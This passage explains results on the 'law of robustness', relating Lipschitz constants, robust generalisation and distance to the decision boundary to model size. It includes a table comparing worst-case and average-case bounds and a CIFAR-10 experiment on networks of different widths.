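A score with a small Lipschitz constant can also fail on new data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the law to robust generalisation, which is whether low loss under attack on training data carries over to new data. Suppose the label noise has variance 0.25, and a score with a Lipschitz constant of 1 fits the training labels with a mean squared error of 0.04. A perturbation of length 0.1 changes the score by at most 0.1, so the training loss under attack is at most (0.2 + 0.1)², or 0.09. On new data, the loss is at least 0.25 because no score can predict the noise. The paper's general bound on the Lipschitz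 constant again grows like n^(1/d) and doesn't depend directly on the number of parameters.

Von Berg and colleagues extend the law to predicted labels by bounding the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. If a classifier fits the training labels better than the best achievable error rate, this distance is at most of order √(p/(nd)), apart from a term that shrinks as d grows. So a large average distance again requires about nd parameters. The theorem covers finite sets of classifiers, with the logarithm of their number in place of p. For infinite families, they instead bound the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant.

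The table shows which of these results concern the worst case and which an average.

| Source | Quantity it bounds | Over inputs | Around each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and Sellke | Lipschitz constant | Worst case | Worst case |
| *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* | Lipschitz constant | Worst case | Worst case |
| Peter | Lipschitz constant | Worst case | Worst case |
| More and colleagues | Lipschitz constant | Worst case | Worst case |
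| von Berg and colleagues | Distance to the decision boundary | Average | Worst case |
| Schmidt and colleagues | Error rate under attack | Average | Worst case |

Averaging over inputs therefore doesn't remove the need for more parameters or more data when the quantity averaged is a worst case around each input. The law doesn't apply to the mean squared gradient because that quantity involves no such worst case.

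Von Berg and colleagues also measured how stability changes with model size. They trained fully connected networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 until each classified at least 99% of the training images correctly, then used attacks to estimate the distance to the decision boundary. The average distance increased with width and then levelled off, much as test accuracy did. The networks reached only about 50% test accuracy, but the result is direct evidence that larger models can be more stable on average without adversarial training.
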